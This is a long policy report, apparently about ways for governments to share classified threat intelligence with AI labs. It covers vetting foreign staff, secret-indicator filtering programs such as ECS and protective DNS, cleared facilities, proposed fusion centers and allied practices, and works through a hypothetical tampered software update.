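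The rules against discrimination by citizenship status mainly cover hiring and firing, so a lab has more freedom to decide which employees attend a classified briefing, especially when the government has set the conditions for entry. Moving everyone from one country off sensitive projects would be legally riskier, since it would look like discrimination by national origin.

### Vetting or exclusion

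Khawam and Schnabel argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) that risk-based vetting can let American labs protect national security and still recruit the world's best researchers. Such vetting generally means checking people more closely the more damage they could do, and looking for signs of risk in the individual instead of relying on citizenship. Mulligan takes a similar view of foreign hires, whom she called a "national strategic asset".

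Others want the industry to focus on hiring US citizens. Palmer Luckey of the weapons maker Anduril and Shaun Maguire of the investment firm Sequoia Capital renewed that argument after the OpenAI arrest, according to the Post. Maguire accused Silicon Valley of "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft". In March 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, wrote in court papers that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was among the department's concerns about the company. An official who shares that concern might hesitate to warn such a lab.

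The best argument for excluding foreign staff is that the government already does it. If officials won't show a Secret report to a Canadian engineer, it seems inconsistent to let him handle model weights that may be more valuable to a foreign state than most Secret reports. Some governments can also put pressure on staff by threatening their relatives back home, and a lab's background check can't remove that pressure. However, the government can find enough capable citizens for most of its jobs. If Mulligan's estimate is even roughly right, a lab that hired only Americans would give up half of the leading researchers, and some would go to work for its foreign rivals.

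Citizenship is also an unreliable test of loyalty. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who did some of the worst damage in the history of American intelligence, were both citizens with clearances.

The choice between excluding non-citizens and vetting everyone depends on how many foreign agents each approach catches and how many honest employees it affects. In a hypothetical lab with 4,000 employees, 1,000 are not US citizens. Four employees secretly work for foreign states, and three of those four are non-citizens. Excluding all non-citizens would remove three of the four agents, along with 997 honest people. Vetting everyone would catch two of the four if it detects half of them, and would wrongly flag about 80 honest people if its false-positive rate is about 2%.

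Here, excluding non-citizens stops one more insider than vetting does, but loses about twelve times as many honest staff. That security advantage disappears if the foreign services respond by recruiting a single citizen to replace the people they lost. The comparison also depends on how well vetting works. If the checks caught only one insider in four, which is possible when a professional service has prepared its recruits for them, exclusion would still look better on security alone, even after that replacement.

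The OpenAI case gives some reason to doubt that a single check at hiring is enough. Dwoskin and colleagues report that the defendant had attended the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked at Meta, lived in the United States for more than a decade and held a green card. He was also a part-time partner in a fund that invests in Middle Eastern technology. In a podcast a month before his arrest, he said that he belonged to a group advising Saudi organizations, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Slashdot. Regular questions about outside work might have revealed these ties, but such ties are legal and common, and most people who have them pose no threat.

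Ordinary access controls might have helped more. Tucker reports that the conference room had no camera when someone installed the recorder, and that the defendant was near the room nearly a dozen times in September although he was not authorized to use it. Locks and cameras work regardless of an employee's citizenship. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who similarly say that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

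A blanket ban on foreign staff therefore seems hard to justify, at least while labs have less drastic measures that they haven't fully used. It could also make insiders harder to find. One OpenAI employee told the Post that colleagues were discussing whether the arrest would bring government pressure not to hire foreigners. People who expect to lose their jobs over their nationality may be slower to tell the security team that an official from their home country has contacted them, and those reports are among the few early signs of recruitment that a lab can get without an agency's help.

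The one real benefit of exclusion for classified warnings is that every employee would be eligible to apply for a clearance. A lab can get most of that benefit far more easily by making sure at least two citizens know how to run each critical system. In the vendor case, the Canadian could spend a few afternoons teaching two American colleagues how the cluster installs updates. He would not need to know about any threat, and the training would be just as useful if he fell ill.

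## Can a company be protected by secret indicators it never sees?

A lab's engineers would not need clearances, whatever their nationality, if someone else could use the secret for them. The US government has tried this since 2011. It gives classified indicators to a few cleared telecommunications companies, which use them to filter their customers' traffic without showing the customers the list. The best-known version is Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS), run by DHS and later by CISA. In the invented case, the Canadian engineer could keep running the cluster while a telephone company's equipment checked for the one domain name in the intercept.

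### From a secret list to a blocked connection

In the process described in DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* (2013), an agency supplies an indicator, which may be a domain, an IP address, an email header, a file or a string of characters. DHS analysts remove unnecessary personal details, test the indicator for false alarms and send it to the provider over a secure channel. The provider's cleared staff turn it into a signature, a pattern that a machine can match automatically, and run it against the customer's traffic.

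The program began with two services. The first is called DNS sinkholing. A computer normally looks up a server's numerical address before connecting to it by name. If the name is on the secret list, the provider answers with the address of a harmless server, so malware on the customer's network can't reach its operators. The second scans incoming email and can quarantine messages with malicious attachments or links.

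DHS later added netflow analysis, in which the customer gives the provider records of which machines exchanged data with which addresses, and how much. The provider compares these records with the government's list and sends alerts in near real time, but it can't block anything this way, according to HSToday. A customer can buy this service from a provider that doesn't carry its internet traffic.

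When a signature matches, the provider notifies the customer. DHS left the content of that notice to the provider's contract with the customer and to "any applicable security requirements", so one customer might learn more than another. If the customer agrees, the provider also tells DHS the time of the match, the indicator and the customer's industry, but not the customer's name.

Even an alert with little detail could be useful. If the lab learned only that a certain machine had tried to reach a malicious site, its engineers could examine the machine, find the tampered update and identify the vendor. Classification rules don't cover what the engineers find on the lab's computers, although the provider's terms might limit what they could say about the alert.

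### Two detections out of 52

The Pentagon and DHS launched the pilot in 2011 with 17 defense contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. That August, about halfway through its planned 90 days, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said it had already stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions. Miles's *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses* also quotes him crediting the pilot with "hundreds of signatures we wouldn't previously have seen".

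An evaluation by Carnegie Mellon University and the Pentagon found that only two of 52 detected cases of malicious activity resulted from NSA data the companies didn't already have, according to Washington Post reporting summarized by ExecutiveGov.

Lynn and the evaluators may have counted different things. One attack can involve many attempted intrusions, and a signature that was new to some participants may have been familiar to others. Lynn also had a reason to describe the program favorably, because he wanted more companies to join. The evaluation seems the better guide to what the secret data added.

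Two in 52 is about 4%, though with so few cases the long-run share could plausibly be as high as 13%. The figure also doesn't measure how serious the two cases were, and a single detection could justify the whole program if it stopped the theft of a weapon design or a frontier model. In the vendor case, the domain might well be in that small group, because a domain registered for one operation won't appear on any commercial list. The evaluators also thought that the program could do more for companies whose defenses are weaker than the big contractors', and that internet carriers could be trusted with the NSA's data.

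Five of the 17 contractors left during the pilot to spend their money on "other corporate priorities", and one provider withdrew at the end, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon cyber-threat sharing program lost participants* (2012). Four of the five contractors were considering a return if they could get the signatures directly from the government, so they may have objected partly to paying a middleman.

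### Slow growth after the pilot

DHS took over the government's dealings with the providers in 2012, and the pilot became a standing program that May. In February 2013, Executive Order 13636 directed DHS to extend it to all 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

A year later it had reached three. DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) counted 40 participating organizations and only two working providers. Another 22 organizations had signed agreements to become providers or to use the indicators on their own networks, but most lacked the required security arrangements. Vetting could take eight months. DHS defended the strict process by noting that the indicators could be classified as high as Top Secret SCI. That would include the intercept, if the NSA agreed to release the domain.

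Providers received 50 to 60 indicators three times a week. One provider told the auditors that most of the information was unclassified and available elsewhere, and that some of it was redundant. The auditors also found that DHS's analysts reviewed everything by hand and couldn't confirm that the indicators were accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the department's 2013 statement that it tested them for false alarms. DHS replied that it had installed a new analysis system in May 2014 and that human review protected privacy.

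The program later opened to every US-based organization, so an AI lab would not have had to prove it was critical infrastructure. In May 2021, CISA (2021) listed three providers (AT&T, Lumen and Viasat) and described ECS as the only commercial product that used classified threat information to protect networks.

### What is available in 2026

It isn't clear whether ECS still operates. CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* page is now in an archive of material that may not reflect current programs. Lumen's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services* still advertises the service, but the page is undated and may be old. CISA doesn't appear to have announced a closure. A lab that wanted the service would have to ask one of the three providers.

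The NSA has a newer service for defense contractors that works in a similar way. The service, protective DNS, blocks lookups of malicious domains. The NSA began testing it in 2020. About six weeks later, the agency's cybersecurity director, Anne Neuberger, said it could cut malware attacks on a network by 92%, according to FCW's *NSA launches pilot program to secure defense contractors* (2020). The NSA now offers it to contractors for free. It also offers them threat intelligence, automated penetration tests and a search for weaknesses in their internet-facing systems.

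*National Security Agency Cybersecurity Services* (2024) reports 4 billion blocks through protective DNS, of which more than 140 million came from indicators the NSA supplied. That is about 3.5%, close to the share in the 2011 pilot. The two figures aren't really comparable, because one infected machine can repeat the same lookup thousands of times, and the NSA's indicators need not all have been secret. But both suggest that ordinary commercial data provides most of the protection. A lab can buy protective DNS based on such data without waiting for the government.

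To use the NSA's services, a company needs an active Pentagon contract or access to the Pentagon's non-public information. Some labs probably qualify through their agreements to deploy models on classified networks. But the services exist to protect the Pentagon's information, so a lab would need to check whether they cover the cluster where it trains commercial models. A lab that lost its contract under NSPM-11 might also lose this protection. However, the memorandum's partnerships can include technical support of the kind defense contractors receive, and protective DNS would be an obvious first service to offer.

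The Pentagon also shares threat information directly with contractors through its Cyber Crime Center. Host (2026) reported in *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program* that the center's information-sharing program was seeking new members in May 2026 after briefly pausing admissions.

Through its CyberSentry program, CISA monitors the networks of critical infrastructure companies that volunteer. CISA (2023) says it often uses sensitive information from government or international partners. According to CISA's *CyberSentry Program Launches Webpage*, it can use that information before sharing it more widely, and each participant gets a dashboard for its own network.

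The Trump administration's fiscal 2027 budget request proposed cutting CyberSentry by 75%, which CISA attributed to better technology, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The request would also end development of a separate program of commercial security services for critical infrastructure, which Congress told CISA to create in fiscal 2023, according to CISA (2025).

### Trying it on the vendor case

Suppose the lab signed up for such a service long before the intercept. The NSA approves the domain for release to the provider, which adds it to the list on day four. The lab's machines keep fetching updates from the vendor, so the foreign service sees no change in their behavior. On day ten, the tampered update arrives and tries to contact its domain. The provider redirects the connection to a harmless server and alerts the lab.

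Blocking an attack with secret indicators is less likely to expose the source than a warning that makes the lab drop its vendor, because nothing visible happens until the attack is under way. The foreign service would then see that its software had failed to make contact, but a strict firewall or a programming mistake could explain that.

The lab would still have hostile software on every machine in its training cluster. Software meant to ruin training might never need to contact an outside address. It might also have a second domain that the officers didn't mention, or connect directly to a numerical address without a lookup. The NSA could instead ask the provider to block the vendor's update server, which would keep the tampered file out. But the lab's machines would then stop fetching updates, which is the change that might expose the source.

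If the lab rents its machines in a cloud data center, the cloud company's own servers, rather than a telephone company's, may answer the cluster's lookups. An intruder could then copy the weights to another account in the same cloud, and the traffic would never pass through the telephone company's equipment.

| Threat to the lab | What a telecom provider might see | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered update looks up the known domain | The lookup | Blocked |
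| Tampered update uses an unlisted domain | An ordinary lookup | Missed |
| Intruder copies weights between accounts in one cloud | Nothing | Missed |
| Employee copies weights to a portable drive | Nothing | Missed |
| Foreign company distills the model through paid accounts | Encrypted requests that resemble those of other customers | Almost always missed |

Sinkholing works even on encrypted connections, as long as the provider handles the lookup. The provider needs only the name of the destination, and DHS says that is all it can learn about the blocked connection. But encryption prevents the provider from recognizing model weights inside a connection it allows.

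Netflow records would help a little, since they show destinations and volumes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours, so a prompt alert could let the lab stop the transfer partway. But the provider would alert the lab only if the destination was on the government's list. The lab could set its own alarm for any unusually large transfer, which would work even if no agency knew the address.

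Sinkholing is poorly suited to stopping distillation because it acts on domain lookups made by the lab's machines, whereas distillers connect to the lab from outside. A secret list of proxy addresses might produce matches in the netflow records, but many honest customers may share those proxies, and only the lab has the account records that could separate them from the distillers.

A cloud company would be better placed than a telephone company to apply secret indicators for a lab, because it can see traffic inside its own data centers. It would first need accreditation and cleared staff. The lab could also apply the indicators itself. The Department of Defense's *DIB Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (DECS)* allowed contractors to do this on their own networks, but only if they had cleared people and facilities.

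### Alarms that nobody can explain

Suppose the secret list contains a file-sharing site that both attackers and honest engineers use, and a training job fails because it can't download a file from that site. The engineer on duty can't see the list, and the provider's staff, who can, may not be allowed to explain the block. She may decide that the provider has made a mistake and switch to another lookup service, which would let the job run but remove the cluster's protection.

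The inspector general's doubts about accuracy make this more worrying. Because customers can't see the evidence, the agency and the provider must check each indicator more thoroughly than they would a public one. A sensible contract would at least let the lab ask for a second review and get a yes or no answer within an hour. It should also let the lab exempt a site in an emergency, at its own risk.

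### What attackers could learn from a block

A foreign intelligence service could use the filter to find out what the NSA knows. Because ECS was open to any US-based organization, the agency could have signed up through a front company, looked up each of its own domains and noted which ones the provider redirected. A block on a domain the agency had never used would suggest that someone had been listening to its officers.

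This gives the NSA the strongest reason to withhold the domains that only it knows about, the ones that make a secret list worth having. That may help explain why one provider received so many indicators that were available elsewhere, although the auditors didn't suggest this.

The NSA could reduce the risk by asking the provider to apply the domain only to the threatened lab's traffic, if the provider's system allows that. A front company would then learn nothing by testing the domain, but a few of the provider's employees would learn which lab was the target.

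### Who is doing the filtering?

A small group of approved providers has strong bargaining power, because customers can't buy the same protection elsewhere or judge whether it is worth the price. The arrangement could be more awkward for AI labs if cloud companies became providers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power and also develop their own models, so one of them might learn that a competitor was under attack before the competitor did. The government would need to restrict who inside the cloud company could see the alerts.

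Providers also become attractive targets because they hold the government's secret indicators. In 2022, less than a year after CISA had named Viasat as a provider, Russia attacked the company and disabled modems on a satellite network serving Ukraine and other parts of Europe. Nothing public suggests that the hackers obtained any of the indicators, but the attack shows that a foreign state may target a provider.

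Privacy objections to the pilot date from its start. EPIC, a privacy group, sued for records about the NSA's work with carriers that filtered contractors' traffic. The NSA said it would not directly monitor the contractors' networks. Three years later, EPIC complained in *DHS Releases Cybersecurity Report, NSA Role Remains Murky* (2014) that official reports had still failed to clarify what the NSA did.

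DHS's safeguards address part of the objection. The government receives only brief reports of matches, and employees of participating companies see a notice that their network may be monitored. But people outside the company who email an employee don't see that notice, and the provider may still scan their messages. For a lab, blocking domain lookups is the least intrusive option, because the provider doesn't read messages or users' conversations with the lab's models. CyberSentry would be harder to justify to customers, especially foreign ones, because a US agency does the monitoring itself.

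The promised anonymity would also be weak in the vendor case. If the provider applied the domain only to one lab's traffic, the NSA would know from any reported match which company was infected, even if the report didn't name it. The lab might welcome that, since the agency would learn of the attack at once and could send help. But the lab should decide before signing the contract whether to allow such reports, because DHS let providers send them only with the customer's permission.

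## Should AI companies have their own classified facilities and cleared security teams?

A secret filter can block a domain, but someone at the lab has to decide whether to stop a training run or investigate an employee. Several groups have proposed ways to let that person read the original intelligence. Their proposals combine cleared staff, accredited rooms and a government office that sends the reports, and differ mainly over who should run that office.

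### What the labs asked for

When the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan in March 2025, Anthropic (2025) asked for classified and unclassified channels between frontier labs and the intelligence agencies, similar to the sharing centers that other industries run. The channels would carry warnings about hacking and anything either side noticed about foreign actors misusing models. Anthropic also asked the government to speed up security clearances for people in the industry.

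A week later OpenAI sent its own proposals, signed by Chris Lehane, its vice president of global affairs. Lehane (2025) called for a single "front door" to the federal government, overseen by the Commerce Department. Companies that used it would receive classified intelligence on threats such as Chinese economic espionage and, as part of the same deal, protection from some state AI laws.

A point of contact at the Commerce Department would be easy for a start-up to find. But Commerce is not part of the intelligence community, so it would depend on other agencies for the reports.

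### How experts ranked the idea

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) suggests helping labs obtain facility clearances through the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, with training and procedures designed for AI companies. Each lab would need facility security officers, who run security at a cleared company, and many labs would also need help from outside firms.

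The government could use parts of the clearance process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services, to vet staff who don't need a full clearance. This vetting wouldn't allow anyone to read the intercept about the vendor's update server, but it might make the NSA more willing to share it, because fear of an insider is one of the better reasons for holding back a warning.

To set the priorities, researchers from RAND and the security company Irregular held five interviews, then ran a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored projects for importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take. Sharing intelligence with labs ranked second of 68 projects on importance, just behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. Government background checks for lab staff scored about half as high on importance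 but ranked eleventh on cost-effectiveness. They made the published top ten after the researchers merged some overlapping projects.

The exact ranks don't mean much. The researchers counted a score of 5 as 100 points and a 4 as only 10, so one enthusiastic participant could move a project several places. The average for intelligence sharing, 46.75, fits twelve scores made up of five 5s, six 4s and a 3. If one of those 5s had been a 4, the project would have fallen from second to fifth. But these scores suggest that almost everyone thought sharing intelligence was important.

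To measure cost-effectiveness, the researchers divided a project's importance by the effort it would take, then divided again to allow for work already under way. Background checks scored more than three times as high as intelligence sharing. On these figures, the combined divisor for effort and existing work was more than six times as large for intelligence sharing as for background checks.

Some of the authors have commercial interests in the subject. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to labs and governments, and two of those three own shares in it. Another co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. They disclose this, and RAND asked its reviewers to look for any effect on the method or the recommendations. According to the disclosure, Irregular could gain from recommendations on testing, auditing, standards and public-private partnerships.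 Clearances aren't listed, so the conflict seems less serious on that subject, although Irregular's researchers helped design the method used for the whole ranking.

### RAND's voluntary option

In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare four ways to improve security at labs. Three are compliance schemes: binding federal standards, security conditions for selling to the government, and an industry-run certificate. They rate the fourth, voluntary cooperation, lowest for the security it would achieve. Intelligence sharing belongs to this fourth approach, but a government could still combine it with binding standards. That might work better than either alone, because a lab with good routine controls needs less detail from a warning.

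The RAND team would start by asking labs what they need. One industry expert told the team that agencies send too much technical data that companies can get elsewhere, and too few assessments that help executives make decisions. A small cleared group is well suited to receiving such assessments, because executives can respond to them by paying for better security.

Mitch and colleagues also describe a way to share information in stages. The intelligence agencies write a tearline about a phishing campaign, and a lead agency sends it to the labs. The labs search their systems and report back, even if they find nothing. The lead agency then gives more details only to labs that found signs of the campaign.

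The same approach could help if the two foreign officers had named the vendor but not the lab. The agency could ask every lab which outside tools update themselves on its training cluster, then share the rest of the warning only with labs that had listed the vendor's tool. The other labs would learn little, and the analyst would not have to guess which labs were at risk.

### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

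In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center that government and labs would govern together. Hersman, a researcher at GovAI, used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction.

Analysts at the center would combine secret intelligence with what labs see on their services. An intelligence agency might know that a hostile weapons program is interested in a certain pathogen, while a lab might notice strange questions about it from a group of new accounts. Either fact alone could look harmless. The center would also test frontier models under classified conditions, assess whether publishing certain research would help attackers, and send warnings in a crisis. Labs and agencies would lend it staff and share the costs.

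Hersman expects clearances to remain slow and the cleared group to stay small and limited to US citizens. The center would therefore rely on a core of cleared experts, give others one-time read-ins, and keep the most sensitive subjects in separate compartments. She thinks spreading secrets widely inside the labs is neither realistic nor appropriate. For wider sharing, she relies on tearlines and "time-driven downgrading", which lowers the classification of information after a set period.

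She doesn't say how long that period should be. For the vendor case it would have to be days, rather than the usual limit of up to ten years. The NSA could show the intercept to the cleared core on day two and agree that the vendor's name would become unclassified on day five unless the NSA objected. Under the present rules, the name stays classified until someone persuades the NSA to release it. But an agency that disliked the idea could choose a later date or keep its best reports away from the center.

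Firewalls would stop regulators and law enforcement from using a lab's reports to punish it, and companies that acted in good faith would get some protection from liability. Labs would report suspicious patterns of use, signs of foreign targeting and findings about what their models can do, but not identifiable user logs or proprietary information. The center would have no role in foreign intelligence collection or domestic law enforcement. But in the vendor case, the lab would want the FBI to investigate the attacker, so the firewall should let a lab ask the center to pass its report to the FBI.

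Hersman puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks ahead of cyber theft, and would begin with biology. She argues that cyberattacks are common and organizations already share unclassified information about them, but nothing comparable exists for biological risks from AI. This is a good reason to start with biology if the main worry is people misusing models, but it is less convincing for the theft of model weights, because the existing cyber organizations mostly can't handle a report like the intercept. A center staffed mainly by weapons experts might also fail to see why a server-monitoring tool mattered.

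Still, the center's rooms and legal agreements would work just as well for sharing a warning about theft. Hersman wanted officials to include the center in the partnerships that NSPM-11 required, but no agency appears to have announced one.

### An existing office as the hub

*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes making an existing office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), a "federal fusion point" for information about AI risks. ODNI would gather classified intelligence, and CAISI would contribute reports from companies and outside testers. ODNI would then send warnings to federal agencies and industry at suitable classification levels.

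The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* uses the Critical Infrastructure Intelligence Initiative, which gives infrastructure companies classified threat briefings, as its model.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) prefer an information sharing center that the Department of Homeland Security would set up. Its members would include five leading developers, the big cloud companies, the NSA, the FBI, CISA and ODNI. They point out that the center proposed in the 2025 AI Action Plan would leave out the companies that develop AI.

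| | Hersman's center | ODNI hub | Sharing center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Government and labs together | ODNI, working with CAISI | Homeland Security sets it up for labs, cloud companies and agencies |
| First priority | Biological and other mass-casualty risks | Getting AI risk information to agencies that defend networks | Attacks on AI developers, including tampering with models |
| Probable use of the intercept | The cleared core reads it and asks for a tearline | ODNI presses the NSA to release a version | Members receive a general alert |

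One clear advantage of ODNI is that the DNI already hears appeals when an originator refuses to release a report, so a hub there could settle disputes that would stall elsewhere. But labs would have no formal say in how it worked, and ODNI closed its own cyber threat center in 2025. The two ideas could also be combined, because Hersman's model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which is part of ODNI, and she hasn't chosen where to put the new center.

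Rosen and Covino also propose a National AI Reserve Corps of cleared experts whom the government could call up. One of these experts could have explained to an NSA analyst why a small software vendor mattered to AI labs. But experts who kept their jobs at labs might learn about attacks on their employers' competitors, so the government would need to choose carefully who worked on which case.

### What a SCIF requires

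A lab can have its models on classified networks without its own SCIF. German (2026) explains in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* that Palantir and Amazon Web Services provided the secure platforms that brought Claude to the Pentagon's classified networks. Mitch and colleagues note that Google already handles classified data, whereas newer labs may lack the infrastructure for it.

Intelligence Community Directive 705 and its technical specifications set the rules for SCIFs. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier that muffles speech and would show signs of a break-in. Builders must protect the openings for ducts, pipes and cables, and some rooms also need shielding against stray electronic signals. The door needs an approved lock, and the alarm must bring a quick response. Visitors generally leave their phones outside.

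A government agency has to sponsor a lab's SCIF, review the security plan before construction and accredit the finished facility. The lab needs separate approval to connect a classified computer network. It also needs a security manager and enough cleared staff to control visitors, look after documents and open the room at short notice.

Costs and schedules vary widely with the size of the room, the building and the equipment. Construction and approval normally take months at least, so a lab can't wait for a warning before starting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small SCIF costs $3 million to build and $2 million a year to run, or $13 million over five years. In the earlier example, a full warning was 20 percentage points more likely than a sanitized one to stop a $500 million theft, so the full warning was worth $100 million more to the lab. The SCIF would pay for itself if the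 lab had at least a 13% chance, over five years, of receiving a full warning that it couldn't have read elsewhere.

The last condition is hard to meet. If the FBI or another agency has a suitable room an hour away, having its own SCIF mainly saves the lab the trip. It becomes more useful if cleared staff need to consult classified material every week, for example because the lab also does classified government work. For most labs, a shared SCIF seems a better first step. Agencies can already agree to share a facility, and several labs in one city could do the same. They would need to stagger their visits, since a competitor who saw a lab's head of security arrive at midnight could guess that something was wrong.

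### Bringing the records to the secret

If the lab in the vendor case had a SCIF with a classified computer, its head of security could search the lab's network records there for the secret domain. The records aren't classified, so she could take a copy into the room on a disk, though the disk would probably have to stay there afterwards.

The foreign service would see nothing, so the NSA would have little reason to refuse permission. The team could also bring in copies of the vendor's earlier updates and check them for tampering that the intercept doesn't mention. If the lab copied its records into the SCIF every Friday, even an insider would notice nothing unusual about that week's copy.

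The lab could do this without its own SCIF by giving the records to the FBI and letting agents search them. But the lab's engineers would search them better, because they know which connections are normal for their cluster and could spot a suspicious one that isn't on any classified list.

If the team finds the domain in last month's records, the uncleared engineers need to clean the infected machines. But the team knew what to look for only because of a classified report, so it can't assume that it may discuss the result freely. The NSA would have to approve the wording the team would use with the engineers, preferably before the search began.

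### What former intelligence officers can bring

Labs have also been hiring people who used to work with secrets, and the Financial Times investigation into recruitment from US intelligence describes other precautions. According to Constantin, OpenAI uses "tented spaces" and turnstiles to close off parts of its offices. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. In a filing before its November 2026 share listing, Anthropic warned that people had applied for jobs under false identities, and that states or competitors could pressure employees after they joined.

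Former officers understand how foreign services approach people, and may notice when a generous consulting offer looks like the start of recruitment. They can also help a lab deal with agencies. An officer who has written tearlines knows which details an originator might release if asked, and can draft a request with a good chance of approval.

Former officials who join an AI lab can't share the secrets they learned in government, because their duty to protect classified information continues after they leave. Their knowledge of current operations also soon goes out of date. Someone who remembers a secret report about attacks on software suppliers can recommend better supplier controls, but can't mention the report to explain why. An adviser may still have a clearance through other work, but that doesn't entitle him to read classified reports on behalf of the lab.

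Personal contacts can't replace an official channel either. An NSA employee who hints to a friend at a lab that it should look at its suppliers may be breaking the same rules as an FBI agent who reads the lab a classified intercept over the phone. Labs without well-known former officials would also be less likely to hear such hints.

### The cost to small firms and to the public

Cleared facilities would probably favor the largest companies. The hypothetical SCIF costs an average of $2.6 million a year, which is 0.026% of revenue for a lab that earns $10 billion but 13% for a start-up that earns $20 million. Large companies are also more likely to already have staff who were cleared for government contracts. A shared center would reduce this advantage. Agencies can also reasonably concentrate on the labs whose models would do the most damage if stolen.

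Giving participants legal benefits as well is harder to justify, because a small developer that could not afford to take part might miss out on those benefits as well as the warnings. OpenAI's 2025 plan was open to start-ups but offered participating companies relief from state laws. Hersman suggests liability relief and export-control protections.

Another objection is that AI companies owe the public an honest account of what their models can do and how well the companies protect them. If a classified report suggests that a foreign state has copied a model, the company might be unable to tell its customers. This is a real drawback, but without cleared staff, nobody at the company could respond to the theft, and its customers still would not learn about it.

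The objection is stronger against the classified model testing in Hersman's plan. If the center found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, officials might classify the result. Outside researchers would then lose information that the lab might otherwise have published, at least in part. To limit this, the lab could keep publishing the results of its own tests and leave to the center only the tests that depend on classified intelligence. It could also publish how many cleared employees it has and how many classified briefings they attend each year.

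### Leverage and mistrust

An agency that sponsors a lab's clearances and SCIF can also withdraw its support. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War and the use of Claude on classified networks. But German reports that the Pentagon barred federal agencies and contractors from doing business with Anthropic during the dispute over military uses of Claude. A lab that could lose its SCIF and cleared team might accept terms it would otherwise refuse.

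A lab can reduce this risk by finding a sponsor that isn't also a major customer, and by asking for a written promise that warnings will continue during a contract dispute, though the promise might not hold in a serious one. Losing access would do less damage if the lab used a shared SCIF and one-time read-ins, because its whole defense would not depend on a room that the government could close.

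The June 2026 takedown of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models has probably made labs more wary of sharing information. Anthropic said the trigger was only a narrow way around the models' safeguards, and it restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement. Hersman says the government's actions seemed punitive and arbitrary, and argues that the two sides lacked a shared set of facts. A lab's lawyers might now question whether it should report a weakness to officials who could respond with another takedown.

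Hersman's firewalls are meant to address that concern, but they would have to bind both the center's staff and the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. A law would be more reliable than a promise, which the next administration could cancel. The law should still let officials act if a lab reports that its model is about to help someone kill thousands of people. Labs could reasonably ask to see the evidence and respond before any other order takes effect.

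Warnings from the government require much less trust than reports from the labs. In the vendor case, the lab needs to tell the NSA almost nothing before receiving the vendor's name. The government could therefore share warnings first and ask the labs for more information later.

### A cleared team that can't brief the engineers

The most practical objection is that the cleared team still can't tell the other engineers what it knows. Hersman accepts this limit, so it matters a great deal who is on the team. Five cleared executives could approve a budget but not safely change the cluster's settings. Once the NSA agreed, a team with the head of security and two engineers who can approve each other's changes could stop the vendor's updates without briefing anyone else.

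Two engineers may be too few. If each is available 80% of the time, and their absences are unrelated, both are available only 64% of the time. With four cleared engineers, at least two are available 97% of the time. All four would have to be US citizens, so a lab should train them on the update system and start their clearances long before it expects a warning.

Secret intelligence can also reach the other engineers indirectly, through government teams that test a lab's defenses by attacking them. Mitch and colleagues explain that some of these teams use classified reports to imitate the methods of foreign services. Such a team could break into a test cluster through its software updates, then give the lab an unclassified list of weaknesses. The engineers could fix all of them without learning which one a foreign service was planning to use. But CISA spent eight months on one such exercise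 at a federal agency, so the lab would need to have finished the test before the NSA intercepted the plan.

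## How do allied governments warn technology companies about state threats?

Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan all give companies some information about threats from foreign states. An American AI lab may have offices in London, Toronto or Tokyo, and the host country's intelligence service might learn of a plot against the lab before the US government does. Neither these allies nor the United States appears to have publicly confirmed warning an AI company about a particular operation.

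Britain warns companies through MI5, its domestic security service, and two bodies that advise them. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) covers threats such as spies and theft, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Canada relies mainly on the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) both intercepts communications and defends networks, much as the NSA does. Two new laws in Japan let the government share secrets with companies.

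| Country | Who discloses | How secret | Who receives it | Duty of secrecy | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | NCSC, NPSA, MI5 | Normally up to Secret for seconded staff, general advice for others | Secondees, start-ups, universities | Secrecy law for secondees | 160 secondees in 2025 |
| Canada | CSIS | Can be classified | Any person or entity | None in the disclosure rule itself | 28 disclosures in the second half of 2024 |
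| Australia | ASD | Apparently unclassified | Approved partners | Probably the partnership's terms | About 129,000 indicators a month |
| Japan, clearance law | Ministries and agencies | Below the most sensitive secrets | Approved companies with a contract | Up to five years in prison | None published |
| Japan, cyber council | The government, through the council | Confidential | Infrastructure operators and IT vendors that agree to join | Rules against unauthorized disclosure | None yet |

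### Britain borrows engineers

Through its Industry 100 scheme, the NCSC brings in staff from private companies for between one day a week and one day a month. Their employers keep paying them, and each secondee needs a Security Check clearance, which normally allows access to Secret material. The scheme had a record 160 members in October 2025, 43 of them new, and had recently added expertise in AI. It isn't clear whether any members work for a frontier lab.

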